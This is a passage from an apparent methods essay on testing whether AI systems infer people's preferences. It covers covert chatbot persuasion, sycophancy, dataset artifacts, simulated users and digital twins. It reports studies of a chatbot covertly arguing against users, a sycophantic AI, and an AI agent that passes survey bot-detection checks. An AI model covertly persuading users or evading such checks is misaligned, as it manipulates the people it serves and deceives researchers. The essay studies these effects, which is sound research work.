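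People may also hear too little of the AI's case to be persuaded by it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert effect may have been small because people could use the chatbot for weeks and rarely mention the policy. In a flight-booking experiment, flights come up in every conversation, so the small effect may not carry over.

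Finally, comparing averages can hide changes that matter for preference inference. Suppose one donor wants to give £10 and another £50, and the AI guesses £30 for both, then talks them both into giving that amount. The average is still £30, but both of the AI's wrong guesses have become right. This probably didn't happen much in Maier and colleagues' study, because the amounts people named before the conversation accounted for about two thirds of the variation in what they eventually gave.

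In another experiment, conversations did bring people's choices closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recruited 1,500 people and gave each of them ten out of 30 decision tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI or went straight to their decision. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Choices by people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after these conversations, although 82% of 249 surveyed researchers expected them to end up further apart.

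If the conversation makes people's preferences more alike, an AI that assumes everyone has average tastes will predict them better, even if it has learned nothing about any individual. So if the experimenter scores the AI against choices people make after the conversation, the no-information baseline has to come from those choices too. A baseline from another group's earlier choices could be too low, which would make the AI seem to have learned more about each person than it had.

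### Separating learning from influence

Five design features help to separate what an AI learned from what it changed.

| Feature | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choices recorded before the talk | A high score gained by changing people's minds | Whether the earlier choices were hasty |
| A group with no conversation | Changes due to noise, time or choosing twice | Why the conversation changed anything |
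| A randomly assigned lean for the AI | Mistaking influence for a good guess | How much an AI with its own leanings would influence people |
| A delayed retest | Politeness and passing enthusiasm | Lasting persuasion |
| Test choices that people don't know will grade the AI | Choosing to help the AI or to match what they told it | Influence they haven't noticed |

The simplest remedy is to have the traveller choose from the held-out menus before she talks to the AI, hide those choices from it, and score its guesses against them. The coin-tossing AI then scores 50% instead of 80%. But she may stick to her earlier choices to be consistent, so the experiment could underestimate how much the AI would influence her in ordinary use. In Maier and colleagues' study, everyone who received advice had first named an amount, while the people without advice had not. That may have reduced the conversations'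 apparent influence.

The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a solution to this kind of problem in 1949. Half of the participants make the earlier choices, and only some people in each half have the conversation. If the AI changes people's preferences less when they have already chosen, the experimenter can measure the difference.

The groups without a conversation also show how often people change their minds anyway. If 15% of travellers switch flights after talking to the AI and 12% switch without talking to it, most of the switching is noise rather than influence. The travellers who don't discuss their flights could instead chat with the AI about an unrelated topic for the same amount of time, so that tiredness and boredom don't differ between groups.

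Assigning the AI's lean at random solves a different problem. If an AI favours JetBlue and the traveller then books JetBlue, it may have influenced her or correctly inferred what she wanted. A coin flip has no connection to what she wants. The experimenter can therefore measure influence as

P(she books JetBlue | AI favours JetBlue) − P(she books JetBlue | AI favours Delta)

This calculation gave 72 points for the analysts. The experiment works best with a separate group of travellers, because an AI that has to argue for a random airline can't also do its best to find out what people want. The strength of the instruction matters too. An AI told to make the best case for one side shows how far people can be moved, while one told only to mention a slight preference is closer to an ordinary assistant.

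A traveller who knows that her choices will be used to grade the AI may also try to make it look good or stay consistent with what she told it. Ellis and Huang avoided this risk by concealing the grading. But concealment doesn't remove influence that people are unaware of, as the analysts showed, so the experiment still needs the other features. The experimenter should explain the purpose afterwards.

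### When talking helps people find out what they want

So far, any change in the traveller's choice has counted as a fault. But suppose she first picks the JetBlue flight, then switches to the direct one when the AI points out that she would have 40 minutes to change planes in Chicago in January. She still wants the same things from a trip, but she has learned something about the flights. Or suppose the AI asks about her last few trips, and she realises that she dreads layovers much more than she thought. In either case, scoring the AI against her first choice would penalise it for helping her. Her second choice is the better answer key by Kleinberg and colleagues' standard of more deliberate choice.

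Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is useful but doesn't settle how to score the AI, because a coin flip decided which of the agent's honest reasons the analysts heard.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that people mainly learn facts from these conversations. Choices converged more when the AI stated more facts. On tasks with a correct answer, people who talked to the AI were also 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. But convergence was unrelated to how long people chatted or how many questions the AI asked, which is evidence against the idea that the AI helped by making them reflect. Reflection might matter more for familiar decisions, such as how to travel, than for tasks people had just read about.

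A delayed retest helps separate a considered change from a passing one. Two weeks after the conversation, the traveller chooses again without the AI. If she goes back to JetBlue, she may only have been agreeing with the AI, or she may have forgotten about the tight connection. If she still wants the direct flight, the change has lasted, but the effects of persuasion can last too. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days.

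People's judgements can also drift over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 57 researchers rated the same research idea again after a delay, and their scores rose by an average of 0.61 points on a ten-point scale. A delayed retest therefore needs a control group that had no conversation.

The retest is most informative in combination with a random lean. If a conversation helps people find out what they want, they should end up in much the same place whichever side the AI took. Suppose we follow travellers who all chose the JetBlue flight at first. These invented figures show how many take the direct Delta flight when they choose again:

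| When they choose again | No conversation | AI favoured JetBlue | AI favoured Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 10% | 25% | 65% |
| Two weeks later | 12% | 38% | 44% |

On the day of the conversation, the AI's lean makes a difference of 40 points. Two weeks later the difference is 6 points, so most of the influence has worn off. But averaged across the two groups that talked to the AI, about 41% now want the direct flight, compared with 12% of people who didn't talk to it. People seem to have learned something from the conversation that didn't depend on which airline the AI favoured. In this case, the later choices are a better answer key than the first ones.

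Another possible explanation is that both versions of the AI talked so much about layovers that stops came to seem more important than they are. To check this, the experimenter could give another group the same facts about the flights in a short written list, with no AI. If this group switches about as often, the facts are enough to explain the change.

The result would be harder to interpret if the AI's lean still made a 30-point difference after two weeks. The AI might have overridden a settled preference, or there might never have been one. The experimenter can test this by having travellers choose from the same menus twice before the conversation. If those who picked JetBlue both times are as easy to move as those who switched, the AI is changing preferences that people already had. If only those who switched move, they probably had no firm preference between these flights for the AI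 to recover.

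## Faults in crowdsourced dialogues and how to find them

Paid participants often have no firm preference for an AI to recover. ReDIAL, a collection of 11,348 conversations about films, came from pairs of crowdworkers, who do small jobs online for pay. One worker in each pair played someone looking for a film, and the other recommended films. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Conversational Recommenders*, He, Steck and colleagues (2023) quote a worker who answered a question about films with "Whatever Whatever I'm open to any suggestion." They explain that crowdworkers often want nothing in particular while they work. The worker had to produce a conversation anyway, so the data partly reflect how people get through such a job.

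An artifact is a pattern that comes from the way researchers collected their data and lets a model score well without the ability they meant to test. Most documented cases are from before 2025 and involve now-obsolete models, but the faults were in the data, so a stronger model can exploit them too.

### How paid strangers produce a dialogue

Lin and colleagues recruited players for their flight-booking game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers needed at least 5,000 completed jobs and a 98% approval rate, and had to pass a 15-minute trial of the game. Each pair then played six games of six rounds in about half an hour. They earned $4 each, plus 20 cents for every 25 points. Players gained 25 points for a correct booking, lost 100 for a wrong one and lost 20 for a request for help.

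At this pace, a pair has 50 seconds per round, and "the JetBlue one" is quicker to type than an explanation. The instructions told users that their preferences were "fake" and asked them to pretend they were real, which may encourage people to recite a list. The instructions also described an ideal assistant who knows that Bob hates overnight flights and books him a "2pm Jetblue to New York", so some workers may have mentioned JetBlue or departure times because the example did. Each user wrote messages for up to six games, so one person's habits recur throughout the data. It isn't clear how much these details affected the data, but similar ones have caused serious problems elsewhere.

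### Answers that give themselves away

The best-known case comes from SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads one sentence and decides whether a second must be true, might be true or can't be true. To build the dataset, researchers showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence of each kind.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone, using counts of words and word pairs. It got 67.0% right, though without the captions it should have done no better than always giving the most common answer, which would have got 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied texts, it got 52–54%, while the most common answer would have got about 35%.

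The workers had used shortcuts. Many contradicted a caption by adding "not" or "nobody", and wrote sentences that might or might not be true by adding a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". Some of these habits probably came from the instructions, which included an example that turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". Both words became signs that a sentence followed from its caption.

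The best model Gururangan and colleagues tested got 86.5% right overall. The model scored 93.4% on the items the simple classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. So it had some real ability, but less than the overall score suggested.

A preference dataset could have the same fault. Suppose workers read our traveller's messages, then write one offer she would accept and one she would refuse. Many will add a drawback to the second, such as "but it has two stops". An AI could then sort the offers without reading her messages, and its score would look like preference inference.

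Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the answers instead, much as an experimenter crosses flight features.

Researchers are still working on SNLI's artifacts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a model that learns less from examples whose label can be guessed from the second sentence alone. This correction raised the model's accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points. But an ordinary test set contains the same artifacts as the training data, so accuracy on it is poor evidence of whether a model has stopped relying on them.

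### Learning the worker

Many crowdsourced datasets come from a small number of people. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one of the 84 workers wrote 24% of the examples. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained the language model BERT on this and two other datasets. They then gave it a label identifying each example's writer. In a separate test, they compared its scores on examples from workers it had never seen with its scores on a random test set of the same size.

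| Dataset | Workers | Accuracy without the label | Accuracy with the label | Change on groups of unseen workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MultiNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

The label's effect was statistically significant for OpenBookQA and MultiNLI. But a model may not need a label, because Geva and colleagues found that BERT could often identify the most productive workers from their writing.

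Some of the unseen workers might have written harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues took the most productive workers one at a time and moved 10–30% of each worker's questions into the training set, without changing the set's size. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that worker's remaining questions quickly rose by 10–20 points, so the model had needed to see how that person writes, and the questions weren't too hard for it. In MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed.

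If the same workers write messages for both training and testing, and each keeps the same preference in every game, an AI could seem to infer preferences when it is only recognising the workers. For example, it could recognise a worker by her spelling and book the direct flights she always prefers without understanding her request. Lin and colleagues prevented this by drawing a new preference for each game. However, they divided their games by score rather than by worker, so the same people may have written messages for both training and testing. Their model could therefore have learned what a particular worker means by "cheap", which might not help it understand anyone else.

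### Copying from the conversation or the profile

Researchers who test recommendation systems on conversations about films usually count every film that the human recommender mentions as a correct recommendation. But a recommender who has suggested *Terminator* may name it again while discussing it. Zhankui He and colleagues found that a rule that just repeats films from earlier in the conversation beat most of the specialised systems. When they counted only films that were new to the conversation, the systems' first suggestions were correct more than 60% less often on average.

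If our traveller and the assistant settle on flight B and then discuss when it lands, an AI could similarly get credit each time it repeats "B". Held-out menus prevent this because they contain new flights. They also avoid another weakness of the film data, where the correct answer is whatever film one paid stranger recommended to another, even if the person looking for a film didn't want it.

Workers can also copy from a description of the role they play. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) gave crowdworkers short character profiles, with sentences such as "I like to ski", and asked them to get to know each other in character. The researchers expected copying, so they told workers not to copy the profiles and had software reject messages that did. They also asked other workers to reword the profiles. "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael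 Jordan".

They then tested whether models could pick a speaker's next message from 20 candidates, where guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Method | No profile | Original profile | Reworded profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 21% | 41% | 21% |
| Trained neural network | 32% | 51% | 35% |

The original profile nearly doubled the word matcher's score, but the reworded one didn't improve it. Even the neural network kept less than a fifth of its improvement with the reworded profile. The workers had evidently reused the profiles' words despite the precautions.

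The word matcher was also good at identifying the hidden profile from a person's messages. It ranked the true profile above a randomly chosen one 94.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy could come from words people copied from their profiles, rather than from an ability to infer what they are like. Similarly, if our traveller's role card says "prefers short layovers" and she types the same phrase, an AI can recover the preference by matching text. Showing her a table of payments instead makes copying harder, although she may still copy the names of the features.

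### Questions that don't need the dialogue

In VisDial, a dataset of conversations about pictures, an AI answers each question by ranking 100 possible answers. It can use the picture, a caption and the earlier questions and answers. According to its creators, 98% of the dialogues contain something that only the earlier turns can explain, such as what "they" refers to.

Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *History for Visual Dialog*, showed people the picture and one question without the earlier turns. Of 885 questions, people felt able to answer 67% with confidence and needed the dialogue for 11%. The figure for whole dialogues can be much higher without contradicting this, since one unclear "they" is enough to count a ten-question dialogue, but the two figures give very different impressions of how much the earlier turns matter.

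Agarwal and colleagues also trained similar models with different inputs. The last column is a score out of 100 that gives credit for every acceptable answer near the top of the ranking.

| What the model saw besides the question | Original answer ranked first | Score with credit for other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Caption and earlier turns | 45.2% | 51.7 |
| Picture | 46.0% | 59.9 |
| All of these | 51.1% | 60.3 |

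Adding the caption and dialogue to the picture raises the score by five points on the first measure and by almost nothing on the second. *Modality-Balanced Models for Visual Dialogue* (2020) also found that models with the dialogue and models without it did better on different measures. *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue* (2018) presented a simple method that used neither the picture nor the dialogue and still did about as well as others on one measure. VisDial's creators replied that the best results require both, but that could be true even if most questions require only one. The models that used the dialogue did significantly better on the 97 questions for which people had needed it.

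A flight-booking dataset would have this fault if travellers summed up everything they wanted in their last message. An AI that read only that message would do as well as one that had followed all six rounds, so a high score would not show whether the AI could learn over an interaction.

### Keeping only the best games

Researchers can also distort a dataset after the conversations are over. Lin and colleagues, for example, tested their models only on the highest-scoring 11% of their games. This selection can be justified, since no AI can learn a preference from messages that don't reveal it, but selecting games this way can also inflate the AI's measured score.

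Suppose half of all users describe their tastes clearly and half don't. A human assistant guesses right in 80% of rounds with a clear user and 50% with an unclear one. Over five rounds, the assistant gets every guess right in 33% of games with clear users, but only 3% of games with unclear users. If the researchers keep only these perfect games, clear users make up 91% of the test. An AI that is right 65% of the time with clear users and 45% with unclear users would score 63% on this test, but 55% if the researchers had used every game.

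Selection can also affect comparisons between models. In Lin and colleagues' game, pairs scored best when the assistant could book without asking for help, which is easier when the user has described lasting tastes. The 91 selected games therefore probably contain more of these descriptions than the rest. That would favour the version of the model that learned only from words. Its five-point lead over the version that learned only from requested flights might be smaller in typical games. To avoid this problem, researchers can choose the test games at random before looking at the scores, and report the best games separately.

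### Participants who use AI

Participants can now ask a chatbot to write their messages. This would probably make the AI under test look better at inferring preferences, since Ellis and Huang's agents did slightly better with instructions written by Claude than with instructions people wrote themselves.

Participants can also be fully automated. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, describes an AI agent that fills in surveys and passes standard quality checks 99.8% of the time. The checks included logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", questions meant to expose an AI because it can answer them and most people can't.

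This shows what an agent can do, but not how many participants are agents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and later papers overstate the case and confuse separate risks. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that found no such infiltration yet. That study also has Prolific employees among its authors. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher, called it "rigorous" but said the problem also includes people who give fraudulent answers, sometimes with a language model's help.

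For preference experiments, human participants who use a chatbot to help them write may be a bigger problem than bots. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) links this kind of help to homogenisation, meaning people's answers become more alike. If travellers with different tastes send similar messages, the AI loses the differences it needs to tell them apart.

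Recent experiments try to detect such help. Ellis and Huang lost about 8% of the people who finished their study by excluding those who had pasted text. Fish and colleagues combined telemetry, which records how people enter text, with Pangram, a program that classifies text as human or AI-written. They excluded a participant if, for any of her written dilemmas,

- she had pasted at least 80% of the characters and the number of recorded inputs was less than 80% of the text's length, or
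- Pangram classified at least 95% of the text as AI-written.

These rules can make errors in both directions.

| What the participant does | Typing and pasting rule | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes a chatbot's answer | Excludes her | Probably excludes her |
| Retypes a chatbot's answer by hand | Misses it | May exclude her |
| Asks a chatbot for ideas and writes her own text | Misses it | Probably misses it |
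| Writes her own text elsewhere and pastes it | Wrongly excludes her | Probably keeps her |

Even a good classifier wrongly excludes some people. Suppose 5% of 1,000 participants use AI, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 55 people, including about ten who wrote their own text. Classifiers also have little text to assess in a dialogue, where a whole message may be "the JetBlue one". It is therefore better to record typing and pasting throughout the conversation and report results with and without the suspected cases. Strict exclusions can also skew the sample. Fish and colleagues removed 35% of their participants for all reasons combined, and those who remained may be more careful than the people an AI will serve.

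Some suspicious text comes from people who aren't using AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that research on apparent bots found people abroad with poor English who wanted to earn money from surveys. Some people also buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker IDs, so several people may have used the same ID.

### An audit in five steps

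Researchers can test a dataset by damaging it in several ways and measuring how well an AI still does. But the AI may fail only because the damaged data look unfamiliar. To rule this out, researchers should train a new model on the damaged version, as Gururangan and colleagues did, or show a language model some damaged examples with the correct answers.

1. **Remove the dialogue.** The AI sees only the menu. It should do no better than an AI that knows which preferences are common. If it does, something in the menus gives the answer away, such as an option that stands out.
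2. **Remove the menu.** The AI reads the dialogue and chooses between flights A, B and C without knowing anything about them. It should do no better than guessing. A higher score may mean that the right answer is too often in the same place or that the dialogue mentions its letter.
3. **Shuffle the turns.** If researchers reorder whole rounds, keeping each message with its menu, the score should stay the same, since by Bayes' rule the order of the evidence doesn't matter when the preference is fixed. If they move messages to the wrong menus, the score should fall, because "the cheap one" now points to a different flight. If it doesn't fall, the messages may be plain lists of tastes, and the test doesn't require the AI to interpret choices in context. In a free conversation, each question has to stay with its answer.
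4. **Swap in another person's dialogue.** As with scrambled answers, the AI should follow the new dialogue, so it should match the original traveller's choices only as often as the two people happen to agree.
5. **Split by worker.** Researchers test the AI on workers whose messages it never saw in training or in examples, and compare this with a random split of the same size. The scores should be about equal. In a two-person game, neither player should appear on both sides of the split.

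The table gives the expected scores for an AI that gets 100% on intact dialogues. These scores apply when each traveller has one of three preferences, each preference leads to a different flight on the menu, and the order of the flights is balanced. For a weaker AI, its score on intact dialogues replaces the 100%.

| Test | Preferences equally common | 60% want direct flights, 20% JetBlue, 20% expensive flights |
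|---|---|---|
| Intact data | 100% | 100% |
| No dialogue | 33% | 60% |
| No menu | 33% | 33% |
| Whole rounds reordered | 100% | 100% |
| Another person's dialogue, scored on the original traveller | 33% | 44% |
| New workers | 100% | 100% |

Without the dialogue, the AI can be right 60% of the time in the last column by always choosing the direct flight. With a random person's dialogue, it is right whenever the two people share a preference, which happens with probability 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44%. Small deviations from expected scores mean little, because with 100 test menus, an AI that only guesses will usually score between 24% and 43%.

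### Shortcuts that an audit can miss

Failing to find a shortcut in such an audit doesn't prove there is none. Suppose an AI only matches airline names in the traveller's messages to airline names on the menu. Without the dialogue or the menu, it has to guess. With another person's dialogue, it follows that person's words, and it can still match names in new workers' dialogues because they mention airlines too. It keeps its score when messages move to the wrong menus, but so would an AI that had understood plain statements of taste. The audit could therefore clear a dataset on which matching the word "JetBlue" is enough. Finding this shortcut requires conflict items, where the JetBlue flight is the wrong one. Rewording the messages, as Zhang, Dinan and colleagues did with their profiles, can expose other kinds of copying.

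An audit's result also depends on which model researchers use. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a word-counting classifier given only the second sentence of each pair got 64% right on SNLI, while BERT got 72%. An audit with only the weaker model would have underestimated the fault, and today's models may find patterns that neither could. The presence of a shortcut in a dataset doesn't prove that a given AI used it, so researchers should also compare the AI's scores on items where the shortcut works and items where it fails.

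The remaining option is to collect a small new dataset with different workers, instructions and interface. If the AI's score drops sharply, it may have relied on how the first group of workers did the job, even if nobody can identify which of their habits it learned. If the score holds, it did not depend on quirks of the original data, including those nobody thought to look for, but it may still depend on habits that both groups share, such as naming a flight by its airline.

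## Simulated users in place of people

Collecting new conversations from workers is slow and expensive, so many researchers instead use a simulated user, which is a language model told to play a person with a given profile. The experimenter writes the profile and therefore knows what the simulated user wants. The experimenter can also test the same simulated user with fifty AIs and rerun any conversation. But an AI that can infer what a simulated user wants may not be able to do so with a real person.

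### A language model in every role

Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, built a benchmark in which language models play every part. A conversation runs as follows:

1. The user model receives a request, such as restaurants to try in Mumbai, and a hidden preference, such as "I avoid spicy foods."
2. The assistant, which is the model under test, sees only the request and asks one question.
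3. The user model answers truthfully, but it doesn't bring up its preferences unprompted.
4. The assistant writes a complete answer to the request.
5. A judge model checks the answer against every hidden preference. If it satisfies them all, the conversation ends as a success. Otherwise the assistant asks another question, until it reaches a limit.

GPT-4o played both the user and the judge. The assistants were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

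| Task | What the assistant has to discover | Question limit | Lowest and highest success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions | An object, such as a fruit or a landmark | 20 | 7% and 97% |
| Personalised answers | One to three preferences | 10 | 17% and 100% |
| Personalised summaries | Two or three preferences | 10 | 44% and 93% |

These figures are the extremes for single combinations of model and topic. Tsaknakis and colleagues summarise the range as 32% to 98%. All four assistants are now obsolete, so the differences between topics are more useful than the scores. With three preferences to discover, the assistants succeeded 87–93% of the time on medical questions, but only 17–50% on shopping.

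The medical scores look too good. Mistral-7B satisfied all three preferences in 93% of conversations after an average of 2.3 questions. Because that average counts every failure as ten questions, the successful conversations must have averaged fewer than two. Either the user model often revealed several preferences in one reply, ordinary medical advice already satisfied most of them, or the judge was too lenient. A baseline answer written before the first question would help distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark never scores one.

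Ending at the first success also inflates scores. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one bad answer in ten, independently each time. An assistant that learns nothing would still succeed within ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. To check the real judge, Tsaknakis and colleagues had three Claude models vote on whether it had followed its instructions. GPT-4o had done so in 74% of conversations, compared with 41% for GPT-4o-mini and 11% for Mistral-7B. Scoring only one answer, after a fixed number of questions, would at least remove the repeated attempts.

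### Users who recite their profiles

All four assistants talked to the user who avoids spicy food. When each one asked about dietary restrictions, the reply began with the same words: "I avoid eating spicy foods entirely." GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku asked about restrictions in their third question and Mistral-7B in its fourth. Qwen2.5-7B didn't ask until its fifth because it first asked about regions of India and festivals.

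The benchmark therefore tests the skill of asking about the right subject, but it hardly tests inference, because the simulated user's reply is its profile with two words added. A real diner might instead mention a curry that ruined her evening, and the assistant would have to infer her preference from that. Crowdworkers also copy from their role descriptions, but language models do so more reliably.

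The user model also invented tastes not in its profile. It told GPT-4o-mini that it especially liked Indian, Italian and Chinese food, told Qwen2.5-7B that it wanted local dishes from Maharashtra, and told Mistral-7B that it would like butter chicken and biryani. The judge checks only the preference about spice, so an assistant gets no credit for acting on the others. The answer key is exact only for preferences the experimenter wrote down. The conversations are also less repeatable than they seem, since each assistant talked to a user with slightly different tastes.

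An experimenter can reduce both problems by splitting the simulated traveller into two parts. A program stores her preference weights and makes her choices, with as much noise as the experimenter wants. A language model writes her messages from a profile that contains experiences ("you missed a connection last winter and slept at the airport") instead of preferences. The model then has no stated preferences to repeat, but the experimenter still has to check that its messages fit the weights.

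The amount of information a simulated user volunteers can affect results as much as the choice of assistant. In one version of the summary task, the user model could comment on drafts instead of only answering questions. On patent documents, this raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate from 80% to 96% and GPT-4o-mini's from 64% to 100%. The assistants were unchanged, but Claude's 16-point lead disappeared.

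### Easier to serve than people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. In 165 tasks, 451 people and 31 language models played the same customers and dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent's task easier than people did.

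In one task, the customer had to return an air purifier. A human participant answered the agent's request for identification with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three. The table shows how common such differences were.

| Share of the customer's messages that… | GPT-4o | People |
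|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| contain a polite word such as "please" | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| suggest a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Zhou and colleagues combined many such comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. If a habit appears at rate M in the model and H in people, the model scores

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For politeness, GPT-4o gets 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) ≈ 48. The index averages four groups of such scores with two other scores, which measure how closely the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings match the results with real people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

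Asking a model to behave more like a person may not help. In a small trial with 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

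The real gap may be larger than these results suggest. The human customers were also playing a role, and Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which a GPT-5 judge rated the role-playing as good. This may have removed some of the confused or careless behaviour that real customers show. τ-bench specifies what customers should ask for, so it mostly tests whether an agent can carry out a request. The effect on a test of preference inference could be larger still, because a traveller who volunteers her reasons reveals what the AI is supposed to infer.

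### Which people the simulators resemble

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also used τ-bench, but only the shop tasks and with GPT-4o as the agent. Changing only the model that played the customer, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. When participants in the United States played the customer, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

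The gap narrows to about five points when the participants and GPT-4o are compared on the same tasks. The participants did only 18 of the 115 tasks, and Seshadri and colleagues picked those 18 to cover all levels of difficulty equally. On them, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with GPT-4o as the customer.

This small average combines larger differences in opposite directions. Three of the tasks had failed in all five simulated runs but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Three others had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs but only 39.0% of the time with people. The first difference could partly be luck, because a task that normally succeeds 30% of the time has a 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% chance of failing five times in a row, and choosing tasks because they failed picks out such cases. Luck is a weaker explanation for the second. The average task succeeded 67.8% of the time with GPT-4o as the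 customer, so new runs of tasks chosen for scoring 60% should, if anything, have succeeded slightly more often.

How closely simulated users matched people also depended on who the people were. The gap in the table is the average absolute difference between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users across the six difficulty levels.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Gap (points) |
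|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups is statistically significant and grows with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the second group had only 22 people. The differences between countries were not significant. A developer who tested a booking agent only on simulated travellers would not learn that it served some real travellers much worse.

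Here, too, simulated customers were more polite than people. They used polite words in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people. They also asked questions more often, in 18.8% of messages compared with 9.8%. When Seshadri and colleagues told the model to be less polite, the gap shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but grew by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. A single prompt is therefore unlikely to make a simulator resemble everyone.

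Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who caused each failure. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations, and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. Simulated users are therefore good at exposing an agent's mistakes, but they under-represent the misunderstandings and omissions that people introduce, which an AI that infers preferences must also handle.

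### Digital twins

The simulated customers described so far played invented people. A digital twin is a language model that is given a real person's data and instructed to answer as that person would. If twins were accurate, an experimenter could measure someone's preferences once and have the twin make the remaining choices.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 pre-registered studies that compared people with their digital twins on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. Each twin had the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged 0.20. A twin with that correlation would account for only about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation between people. People would not repeat all their own answers either, so even a perfect twin's correlation would be below 1, but probably not nearly this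 low.

According to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), the twins ran on GPT-4.1 and represented 1,784 people. It gives these accuracy scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Basis for the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| The person's full set of earlier answers | 0.748 |

General knowledge of people accounts for 88% of the twins' improvement over random answers. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, 13 earlier choices raised an agent's accuracy from 65% to 74%, while hundreds of answers improved the twins' results by only 0.014. The scales differ, but the contrast makes sense because the lottery agents predicted more choices of the kind they had already seen, while the twins had to answer questions on new subjects.

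The twins' faults would also favour an AI that takes shortcuts. The paper found that twins differed too little from one another, drifted towards stereotypes and behaved more rationally than people. Suppose a consultant prefers to save money, but her twin books direct flights because consultants supposedly like them. An AI that guesses her preferences from her job would agree with the twin but be wrong about her.

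### When the same model asks, answers and grades

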